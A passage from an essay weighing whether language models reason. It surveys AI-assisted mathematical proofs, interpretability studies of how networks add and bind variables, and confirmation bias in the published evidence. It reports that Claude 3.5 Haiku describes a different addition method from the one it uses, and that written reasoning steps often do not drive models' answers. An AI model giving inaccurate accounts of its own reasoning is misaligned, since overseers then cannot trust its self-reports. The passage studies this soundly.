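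The sceptic might instead credit the people involved, and could reasonably object to calling the Riemann proof Claude's alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The objection is weak for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, which Claude found without human input, and for the August attempt, in which the person writing the prompts was not a mathematician. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't rule out hints in the others. But hints could explain the results only if someone already knew a good part of the solution to hundreds of open problems.

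A related worry is that a model might have seen unpublished human work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours that OpenAI's September proof on the equations of fluid flow originated in such work. OpenAI denied them. Even if the rumours were true, they would affect only one result, and it is very hard to believe that people had secretly solved a few hundred famous problems.

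The strongest objection is that mathematics is an unusually favourable subject. A program can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs during training, and a model that writes in Lean can find and repair its own mistakes. Everyday questions, unlike theorems, may also have unstated constraints. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will give advice on errands, manners or motives. Still, until recently, people often cited mathematics as something such systems could not do. Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and that software able to fill in the details of his own proofs was a long way off.

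### Expert results and elementary errors

The model behind the 722 manuscripts also made elementary mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. Small slips are to be expected in long arguments, as in long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves. Mathematicians make them too. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest of the twentieth century, reportedly once gave 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19.

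Few people capable of refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would often overlook that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. If one model did both, its pattern of errors would be unlike any person's. The evidence that any one model does both is indirect, because most of the theorems came from unreleased models that could work for hours, while the everyday failures came from public models, many of which had to answer at once. Giving the unreleased models the everyday questions, with as much time as they had for the theorems, would show whether they make the same mistakes.

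A model could solve a previously unsolved problem and still make silly mistakes without contradiction. Such solutions are clear counterexamples to the claim that these mistakes show a model cannot carry out a long chain of deduction. They do not refute the narrower claim that the model often misses unstated facts, because a model can prove a theorem without having to notice any.

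## Evidence from inside the models

A correct proof or a silly mistake doesn't show what a network computed to produce it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the network itself. They have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number inside an open model and change any of them, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

### Reading the numbers, then changing them

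One method, called decoding, is to record the network's internal numbers on many inputs, then train a simple classifier to predict some fact from them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with short sums in Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Their classifiers could reliably predict the answer only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the model computes the answer in the second half of its layers.

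Decoding shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a laptop's heat indicates how hard it is working, though the laptop doesn't use heat to calculate. Researchers therefore also intervene, for example by removing a part of the network (setting its values to zero or to an average) and checking whether the answer gets worse. They should also remove other parts of similar size for comparison, since damage anywhere might make the answer worse.

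A more precise test uses two inputs that differ in one respect. Researchers run the network on both, copy some of its internal numbers from the second run into the first, and let the calculation continue. If the output changes to what the copied information implies, the network was using that information at that point.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest example is a one-layer transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and to subtract 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more. A clock does the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right.

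It had learned to treat numbers as positions on a dial with 113 marks. On such a dial, 100 is at about 319° and 50 is at 159°. Together they make 478°, which is one full turn plus 118°, the position of 37. This is the right answer, since 150 − 113 = 37. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

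Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network used five dials at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks apart. A single dial would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. On the dial with steps of 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands right beside the correct one, because 8 × 14 = 112, and it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five dials count equally, that wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4, and the correct one gets 5.

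Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relied on the five dials by removing parts of its output. Removing any one dial made the errors significantly larger, and removing everything except the five dials made the errors smaller.

The network adds by multiplying sines and cosines, which is not how people add, but this method gives correct answers to sums that were not in its training data. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to deny that the network can add because its mechanism is not humanlike.

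The same network is also the best-documented case of stored answers hiding a general method. It memorised its training sums after about 1,400 passes through them. The dials formed between then and pass 9,400, but the network kept failing on new sums. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only over the next few thousand passes, as training removed the memorised answers. Training penalised large parameters, and the dials needed smaller ones than the memorised answers did.

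Nanda and colleagues detected the method forming by keeping only the five dials in the half-trained network's output and measuring its errors on new sums. These errors began to fall before the ordinary test scores improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised answers. At pass 9,000 the network had begun to learn the method but still failed nearly every new sum, so testing it then could have led someone to conclude wrongly that it had only memorised.

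### Different methods behind the same score

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on a version of the task with 59 numbers. Some used the method just described, which the researchers call the Clock. Others used the Pizza method, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial and checks which slice of the circle it falls in.

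The Pizza method can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers in each pair are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensated by running several copies of the method on differently arranged circles. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer only 33% of the time, but the copies together were almost always right. Zhong and colleagues also found signs that some networks mixed the two methods.

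That network shows why decoding is not enough. The numbers representing its inputs formed six circles. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three gave only 16.7% and contributed little to the final answers. Someone who only looked for circles would have counted all six as part of the network's method.

Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Networks with similar designs, trained on the same sums, can therefore get perfect scores using different mechanisms, so a perfect score is very weak evidence that a model works as a person does.

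A network's method can also look messier than it is. Researchers had found no tidy explanation of how small networks multiply in this kind of arithmetic. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, the network turned out to convert multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do. For example, to multiply 2 by 6 when numbers wrap round at 7, one can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents. The result, 3⁵, wraps round to 5, as does the ordinary product, 12.

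### Symbols in a large language model

These networks were tiny and did only one task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama3-70B, an ordinary language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it sequences of random words that followed a rule, and it had to supply the last word. Given "cup tree cup", "lamp nose lamp" and "frog door", for example, the answer is "frog", because the rule is ABA, where the third word repeats the first. Other problems used the rule ABB, where the third word repeats the second. The model got 95% of the problems right.

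In 1999 Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules with variables. Because the words are random, knowing which words usually go together is no help. Yang and colleagues traced the model's answers to three groups of attention heads, the units within a layer that each bring information from other tokens:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, replace a word with its role. The second "cup" matches the first word of its group, so it gets the role A.
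2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of roles and predict that an A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has the role A in the last group, which is "frog".

To test for the roles, Yang and colleagues copied the output of the abstraction or induction heads from a second prompt into the first. The second prompt might use the rule ABB: "tree cup cup", "nose lamp lamp" and "door frog". The answer is again "frog", but now "cup", "lamp" and "frog" have the role B. After the copying, the model shifted towards "door", the word with the role B in the first prompt. Since both prompts had the answer "frog", copying information about that word could not have caused the shift, so the heads must have carried the role.

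Removing attention heads led to the same conclusion. As Yang and colleagues removed the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads from the same layers, it fell to zero only after almost all of them were gone.

This is strong evidence that a language model can learn to process something like variables without anyone building them in. It counts against the view that the machinery for processing symbols must be innate. Yang and colleagues attribute that view to Marcus, among others, though he accepted in 2001 that networks can implement symbols. But the task is very simple, and the copying tests used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The heads' outputs also retained traces of the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might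 explain why the content of an argument affects how well models judge its logic, and that the brain may use a similar approximation. They didn't test either idea, and nobody knows the human mechanism well enough to compare it directly with the model's.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on similar patterns to find out when such roles develop. Taylor Webb, whose group defended GPT-3's analogies, worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Variety in the training data mattered most. In one experiment, each word appeared in training only as an A or only as a B. The networks still scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind, but swapping the roles inside them almost never changed the answer as it should. When any word could fill either role in training, the swap worked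 98% of the time.

The two kinds of network would have done equally well on an ordinary test. When the vocabulary was small, a test that reversed the words' roles distinguished them, because networks that had relied on the words themselves failed it. This test resembles the altered puzzles in *Phantom Recall*, and the result supports using altered problems to find out what a model has learned.

Li and Webb reproduced only part of the mechanism found in Llama3-70B. Their transformers developed abstraction heads but not the other two kinds of head, and applied the rule by another method. Even a network without attention passed the swap test in all five runs, so a network does not need the transformer's design to learn such roles.

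### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a more demanding operation. Variable binding means connecting a variable with its value, as when a program sets k = 2. Their transformer had 38 million parameters and learned only to read short programs. A simplified one might contain these lines:

- k = 2
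- j = k
- b = j
- w = j

The last line requires the value of w, so the model has to trace w to j, j to k and k to 2, ignoring b. The real programs had 17 lines and chains of up to four steps.

The model learned in three phases. At first it had learned only to answer with a number, and got about 12% right. Then it used shortcuts, such as giving the number in the first line, which raised its score to 56%. Eventually it learned to follow the chains and got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

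Wu and colleagues tested this with the copying method. They changed the number at the start of a chain, ran the model on the changed program, and copied its internal numbers at one position and layer into the original run. If the model then output the new number, that position was carrying the value. They traced the value along the chain this way and found that attention heads passed it from line to line, with later steps occurring in later layers. They also found that separate parts of the internal numbers held values and variable names. Swapping only one part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for values and 87% for names.

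The model kept its shortcut and still mostly copied the number from the first line when the answer was there. It followed the chain when the shortcut would fail. A model can have both a shortcut and a general method, so finding a shortcut inside it is not evidence that it lacks a general method.

The general method also has limits. The model had only 12 layers, used about one per step, and answered in a single pass, so it would presumably fail on a long enough chain, as the theorems about single passes suggest. The study also doesn't show that large language models handle variables in the same way, though Wu and colleagues cite several other studies that found related mechanisms in those models.

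### Arithmetic by many small rules

The way models do ordinary arithmetic looks much less like symbolic processing. Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, answering short problems such as 226 − 68. They found that the models used a large collection of narrow rules, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised answers.

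One or more neurons implement each rule. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more probable. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Several rules together can narrow down the answer, though no single rule gives it. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. A third rule could then favour 158.

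Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such rules, then switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Each answer depends on several rules, so losing one should not make every answer wrong. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from many of the rules relevant to a particular problem.

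These tests are good evidence that the neurons matter, but it is less certain that a collection of separate rules is the best description of what they do. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns that people would recognise, and the work on multiplication shows that a tidy method can look messy when studied with the wrong tool. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found a more unified method. In these models, numbers lie along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and interventions on the helix affected addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock.

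The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could implement a separate rule or perform one small part of a calculation on the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that earlier evidence of wave-like patterns in addition is significant, but regard these patterns as one part of a more complex mechanism.

Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, not as the separate digits that a child adds in columns. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that receives one digit at a time might learn a different method. They also had the models answer immediately, so their results don't show how a reasoning model does arithmetic when it can write out the steps.

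Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another mix of methods, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit exactly, since 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

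The model describes a different method of addition from the one it uses, as if Ben, who rounds and corrects, said he had added in columns like Ana. It probably learned the explanation from texts that teach addition, and learned the calculation separately, by having to predict the right answers. People also misdescribe how they think, so the mismatch alone does not make the model unlike a person. But it does make a model's account of its method weak evidence about its mechanism.

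### Learning the digits backwards

Networks can also learn the parts of a task in a different order from people. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic, including sums of four numbers such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. A child starts with the ones, because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. The transformers instead learned the thousands digit first and the ones digit last. They did so even when the answer was written backwards, which should have made it easier to start with the ones.

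The likely reason is that the leading digits offer an easier statistical clue. A number in the 900s makes a large total more likely, whatever the other three numbers are. But knowing that one number ends in 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total without knowing how the other three end. The networks therefore behaved at first like someone estimating, with errors scattered around the right answer, and their estimates became more precise as training continued.

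In the pattern the study calls "shattered compositionality", a network learns the parts of a task in reverse order, or several at once, instead of building each part on the one before. The study links this pattern to errors in which the network repeats or swaps parts of an answer, and to worse performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

This is good evidence that the networks did not learn addition as children do. It is weaker evidence about what they had learned by the end, when their errors had fallen almost to zero, because a gradual, statistical start does not determine which method a network ends up with. Nanda and colleagues' network also began with something other than the general method but later learned it. In other experiments, small transformers have learned to add with carrying, using a different part of the network for each step.

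### Whether the written steps do the work

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought that anyone can read, but there is still reason to look inside them. The written steps are themselves an output of the network, which may have reached its answer in some other way. Researchers test this by putting errors into the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

Corrupting one step of a model's written reasoning often hardly affects its accuracy. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting steps that the researchers had singled out lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from no effect. Corrupting a neighbouring or randomly chosen step lowered it by about 2 points. So some steps contribute more than others, but a model can often get the right answer despite an error in one of them. This doesn't mean the whole chain is useless, since a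 careful reader can also recover from one wrong line in a worked solution if the other lines are correct.

Results suggesting that models use their written reasoning also need careful interpretation, because a model may simply copy the last line of a worked solution, such as "The answer is 12". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct steps followed by a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer between 63% and 100% of the time. A model with 14 billion parameters did so 30% of the time, and one with 32 billion only about 1%. If a study corrupts the final line along with the steps, a small model's accuracy may therefore drop because it copies the wrong answer, not because it uses the reasoning.

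In 2025 Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through mazes, with written search steps before each answer. Models trained on steps from unrelated problems did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. The mismatched steps cannot have been a record of how the models solved the mazes, but they may still have helped by giving the network more rounds of calculation before it answered.

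These findings don't show that written steps usually have no effect on the answer. GPT-4, for example, counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly once it had written the letters out. But a sensible chain of thought doesn't prove that the network reasoned that way, nor does a flawed one prove that it didn't reason.

### How complete the accounts are

Researchers have explained the smallest networks most fully. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer that did one kind of sum. In larger models, researchers have mostly explained single, simple tasks. Nikankin and colleagues identified parts of Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of its performance by their measure, but only on two-number sums that the model already got right.

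Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to explain whole models and turned to work it could test on current ones. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which makes that activity easier to inspect. But the translation is still a form of decoding, so researchers also need to intervene on the activity to find out whether the model uses what the translation describes.

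An incomplete account can still settle some questions. If changing a model's internal roles changes its answer as predicted, the model uses those roles, whatever else it does. Failing to find a general method is much weaker evidence that there is none, because such a method might be in a part nobody examined or take a form nobody thought to look for. The tasks studied are also far from those at the centre of the dispute, since none of these studies traced a model as it proved a new theorem or advised someone to walk to a car wash.

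## Confirmation bias in reading failures and successes

Everyone in this dispute has had to choose which prompts to try and which replies to publish, and those choices can bias the evidence even when everyone is honest. Marcus and Davis dropped the prompts that a game version of GPT-3 handled sensibly. Alexander retested only the prompts it had failed. OpenAI published ten mathematical solutions in August 2026 without revealing how many problems it had tried its model on.

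Nickerson (1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. People usually do this without noticing, unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. Nickerson points out that people trying to refute someone else are also biased, because they tend to confirm their own belief that the other person is wrong. A sceptic looking for a model's mistakes can be biased in the same way.

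### The rule behind 2, 4, 6

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspected "numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and become more confident. But every set that goes up by two also fits the real rule, so testing more of them could never expose the mistake. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it, because that set fits the real rule but goes up by one.

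Six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The six tried eight sets on average before they answered, while the others tried fewer than four. The six were much more likely to try sets that conflicted with an idea they had written down. Students who were told their rule was wrong still chose a next set that fitted it more than half the time, and three announced the same rule again in different words.

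A critic who thinks that models cannot reason, and tries only trick questions, is like the student who tests a guessed rule only with numbers that fit it, such as 8, 10, 12. The model may fail because it cannot reason, or because it can reason but is misled by the tricks. An enthusiast who asks only textbook questions has the same problem, since a model could answer them correctly by reasoning or from memory. Both the critic and the enthusiast need questions for which the two explanations predict different answers.

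Selection also happens when people decide what to publish. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) write in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that research on failures typically begins with simple tests that reveal a glaring mistake, followed by larger studies of how general it is. The larger studies are an improvement because they also count passes. But researchers have little reason to scale up a simple test that the model passed, so the literature on failures can grow without failures becoming more common. Companies, by contrast, select for successes in their announcements.

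Third, confirmation bias can affect how people interpret evidence. Nickerson describes an experiment in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthier background judged her work above grade level, and the other group judged it below. People who expect a model to be clever or stupid may likewise interpret an ambiguous reply to fit their expectation.

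### How much one published failure is worth

How strongly a failure counts against an ability depends on how often systems with the ability would fail and how often systems without it would. Nickerson reports that people often ask how well a result fits their favoured hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. In experiments with bags of coloured beads, drawing a bead could make people more confident in their guess about the bag even when that colour was just as likely if their guess was wrong.

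Suppose, with invented figures, that a competent system slips on 2% of items. Someone tries 50 prompts and posts one failure. If the slips are independent, the chance that the competent system supplies at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A system without the ability would produce a failure that someone could post with a probability of at most 1, compared with 0.64 for a system that has the ability. Learning only that there was such a failure therefore multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A reader who began at 50% should move to 61% at most. The table shows how this limit depends on the number of prompts.

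| Prompts tried | Chance of at least one slip | Most that one posted failure can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | 1.02 |

The calculation is the same if the prompts come from 200 users who each ask one question, and only those who get a silly reply post it.

A full count can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the tester reports exactly one failure in 50 items, and that a system without the ability would still get 90% of them right through memory or luck. The competent system has a 37% chance of this result and the other system about 3%, so the result is about 13 times as likely if the system has the ability.

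Published successes have the same weakness. A system that gets an item right by luck 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. A single success picked from those tries therefore multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by less than 1.1.

Critics could object that the mistakes they publish are too absurd to count as ordinary slips. This is a good objection if competent systems rarely make such mistakes. If a competent system made one only once in 10,000 items, it would have a 0.5% chance of making any in a test of 50 items, and a published example could multiply the odds that the system is not competent by 200. But people usually assume the mistake is this rare because of their experience with other people. Capable systems that work differently might make it more often, and few of the critics have tried to estimate how often.

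### Human standards for a different system

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways in which human standards can mislead. They call the first auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure on a test of some ability always shows that the ability is missing. As earlier sections illustrated, a model that has the ability can still fail because the task makes extra demands, because the model has too little computation, or because another process in the network interferes. Animal researchers have a similar problem with the mirror test, in which an animal sees a mark on its own body. An animal that leaves the mark alone may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark.

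An extra task demand excuses a model's failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Experiments can establish the first condition, but the second is harder to establish. This is why Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell could agree that shuffled alphabets lower GPT-4's performance and still disagree about whether it can reason by analogy.

The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model's method cannot be general if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the model matches or beats the average person. The small network that added numbers on dials is a counterexample.

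Millière and Rathkopf anticipate the objection that human cognition is the only proper standard, because people are the only undisputed examples of thinking with language and the models learn from text that people wrote. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a revisable first guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements. If the definition of reasoning included being made of neurons, a computer would fail whatever the experiments showed. They therefore propose to compare algorithms, regardless of the material that runs them.

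This is a good answer to the claim that only humanlike systems can reason. But the question here is whether models reason as people do, so human cognition is the right standard of comparison. Evidence that a model uses a different mechanism helps answer that question, and reporting it is not chauvinism.

Buckner calls a related bias anthropofabulation, which combines human-centred definitions with an exaggerated view of human abilities. Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to it when they assumed, without testing anyone, that people who understand a school problem almost never slip. In Wason's experiment, though, 22 of 29 university students got the rule wrong at first. If a chatbot had given "numbers going up by two" as the rule after trying only sets that fitted it, someone would probably have posted the answer as proof that the machine could not reason.

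### Old failures and newer models

A real, fairly tested failure can still mislead if the model is out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) uses "underclaiming" for research claims that imply current systems are much less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test. The additions fooled many systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the harder version, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described the systems of their own time.

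Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. Findings about an older model may not hold for a newer one. On one set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

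He accepts that careful analysis takes time and that researchers may choose an old model in order to reproduce an earlier effect. But readers of the literature will then compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real. The survey by Song and colleagues still used GPT-4, by then almost three years old, as an example of an advanced model that struggled with stories about false beliefs, though the same passage acknowledged that newer models could solve many of the standard tests.

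Defenders can make the opposite mistake, for example by citing an unreleased model's theorems as evidence about a cheap public chatbot.

Bowman acknowledges that researchers also exaggerate, and he criticises a 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human quality. But he worries that playing down what models can do will not prevent harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system discriminates unfairly between job applicants.

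### The opposite danger

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human traits to things that may not have them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common it is in the wording of research papers. Their program hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

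A = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

A score above zero means that a human pronoun fits better. An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. Among computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate collection of papers on language technology, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

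These figures are good evidence that the wording has changed, but weaker evidence that researchers have become more credulous. A researcher can write that a model "knows" a fact as shorthand. An abstract that mentions the model more often also has more chances to include a sentence that gets counted. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that comparisons with people have been productive, citing chain-of-thought prompting. They worry more about the assumptions behind the wording, such as that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a model.

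In people, certain abilities usually go together, so someone who passes a medical exam can probably also follow a simple story, and someone who can't follow the story would probably fail the exam. Enthusiasts apply the first inference to models, and critics apply the second. Neither inference is safe until someone shows that the abilities also go together in models.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe some models that could correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to apply the definition, in ways that no person who could give it would. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. People also overlook typos in predictable sentences, but a gap this large suggests that many of GPT-4's correct answers depended on guessing a likely message.

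A model can also give right answers while having a badly distorted picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unusual but valid detours, and the street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets. A driver who always knew the next turn would normally have a more accurate map. Such models may still be able to learn a coherent map. In the same study, a model trained on random games of Othello passed the tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did not, probably because the random games covered more of the possible positions.

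Defenders of a claimed ability can also explain away each failure. Nickerson mentions gamblers who do this with their losses and so keep overrating their chances of winning. Suppose a defender has five standard excuses for a model's failures, and each has an independent 30% chance of seeming plausible for any given failure. At least one will seem plausible 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Having a plausible excuse is then even less informative than having one failure to post after 50 tries.

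An excuse for a model's failure is useful when it yields a prediction that can be tested. If the model failed because it had to count letters, its score should rise when it no longer has to count. The test must remove only the counting, without solving the rest of the problem. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model for the same reason. They regard a demand as extra if the failure comes from parts of the system that do not explain its success. A defender who names a cause but never tests for it has only restated the belief that the model has the ability, like the students who announced the same rule in new words.

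### Two readings of similar facts

Nickerson recalls that Darwin's early readers disagreed about what he had shown. The botanist Asa Gray praised him for supporting the idea of purpose in nature, and the biologist T. H. Huxley praised him for discrediting it. Two papers from 2025 disagree almost as completely about language models.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that the models only reproduce patterns from text in which people reasoned. In one of their examples, Bob lies unconscious on a kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A model asked what might have happened answers that he may have slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, and that slipping seems more likely. They attribute this answer to familiar stories about spills. A person who reasoned about the scene could give the same answer, so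 the example doesn't support either view.

Floridi and colleagues treat other results similarly. When models beat people on a test, they suggest that training included many similar examples. When models fail on unfamiliar problems, they say that "the facade can crack". When newer models give more coherent explanations, they take this as support for their central premise, because they believe little had changed apart from scale and data. If a theory predicts success, failure and improvement equally well, none of them can count as evidence for it.

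But they also make the testable claim that people can adapt to a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist while a model may fail. The altered riddles support this, since people did much better on them than models did. However, the best models scored close to the human raters on CORE-100, which counts against the claim as a general rule. Proofs of previously unproved theorems are also hard to attribute to similar examples in training.

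Grzankowski and colleagues defend a moderate version of the opposite view. They call the argument from failures the robustness strategy: a model with some ability should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough, so a failure should lower our confidence that the model has it. They accept that failures can be informative, but think critics underestimate how many other explanations there are for them. They also ask how finely to define an ability. For example, people feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is debatable whether a system must feel it to have beliefs.

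Grzankowski and colleagues compare a mistake made by language models to the Moses illusion in people. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although Noah built the Ark. Models make what may be a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says the injured boy is "my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

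The comparison shows that making this kind of mistake doesn't necessarily mean a model can't reason at all, though they acknowledge that people may be less likely to be fooled by the altered riddle.

They also reply to the claim that a model is "just" predicting the next token. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic problem. Describing someone's brain cells doesn't rule out describing their reasons, and the same may be true of a network and its calculations. This argument answers the objection but doesn't show that any model reasons. The experiments that swapped the roles of words inside Llama3-70B are better evidence, because the two views could have led to different predictions about the results.

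### Practices that constrain both sides

No single practice removes all these biases, but several make them harder to sustain:

- Fixing predictions in advance makes it harder to explain results away. Researchers write down what would count for the ability and what would count against it before they see any answers, as Li and colleagues did for their main hypotheses in the paired study of hidden constraints. Sotala at least announced in advance that later passes on his puzzles would not change his mind.
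- Paired items correct the mistake that Wason's students made, which was to test only cases that fitted their idea. A critic has to include a version where the feared error would give the right answer, and an enthusiast gets no credit for a model that gives the same answer to both.
- Matched instructions guard against auxiliary oversight, as the dispute over nested grammar showed once models received examples. They also limit the help a defender can give, because a model should not get repeated rewordings if people had one attempt. Testing people at all is the obvious remedy for anthropofabulation.
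- Reporting denominators counters selective publication. Testers should give the number of prompts, runs and models they tried, including those they dropped. For failures, Bowman would add what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to preserve successes in later models. That is a reasonable argument about old successes, but it doesn't excuse anyone from reporting how many attempts a success took.
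- Joint studies by opponents address the choice of prompts and the interpretation together. Each side can reject an unfair test before it knows the result. The bet between Alexander and Vitor fixed the descriptions, the deadline and the judge, but it did not settle what a win would show about compositionality, so Marcus could accept the result and reject the conclusion. Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell could avoid this by agreeing what it would mean if numbering the letters of a shuffled alphabet restored a model's score.

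These practices do little about mechanistic chauvinism, because a critic can still reject a model's method for being unfamiliar, however well the model scores. To prevent this, researchers would have to agree before looking inside a model on what makes a method general, such as correct answers on specified kinds of new problem. Enthusiasts also need to agree on this in advance, because Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can project human methods onto a network.
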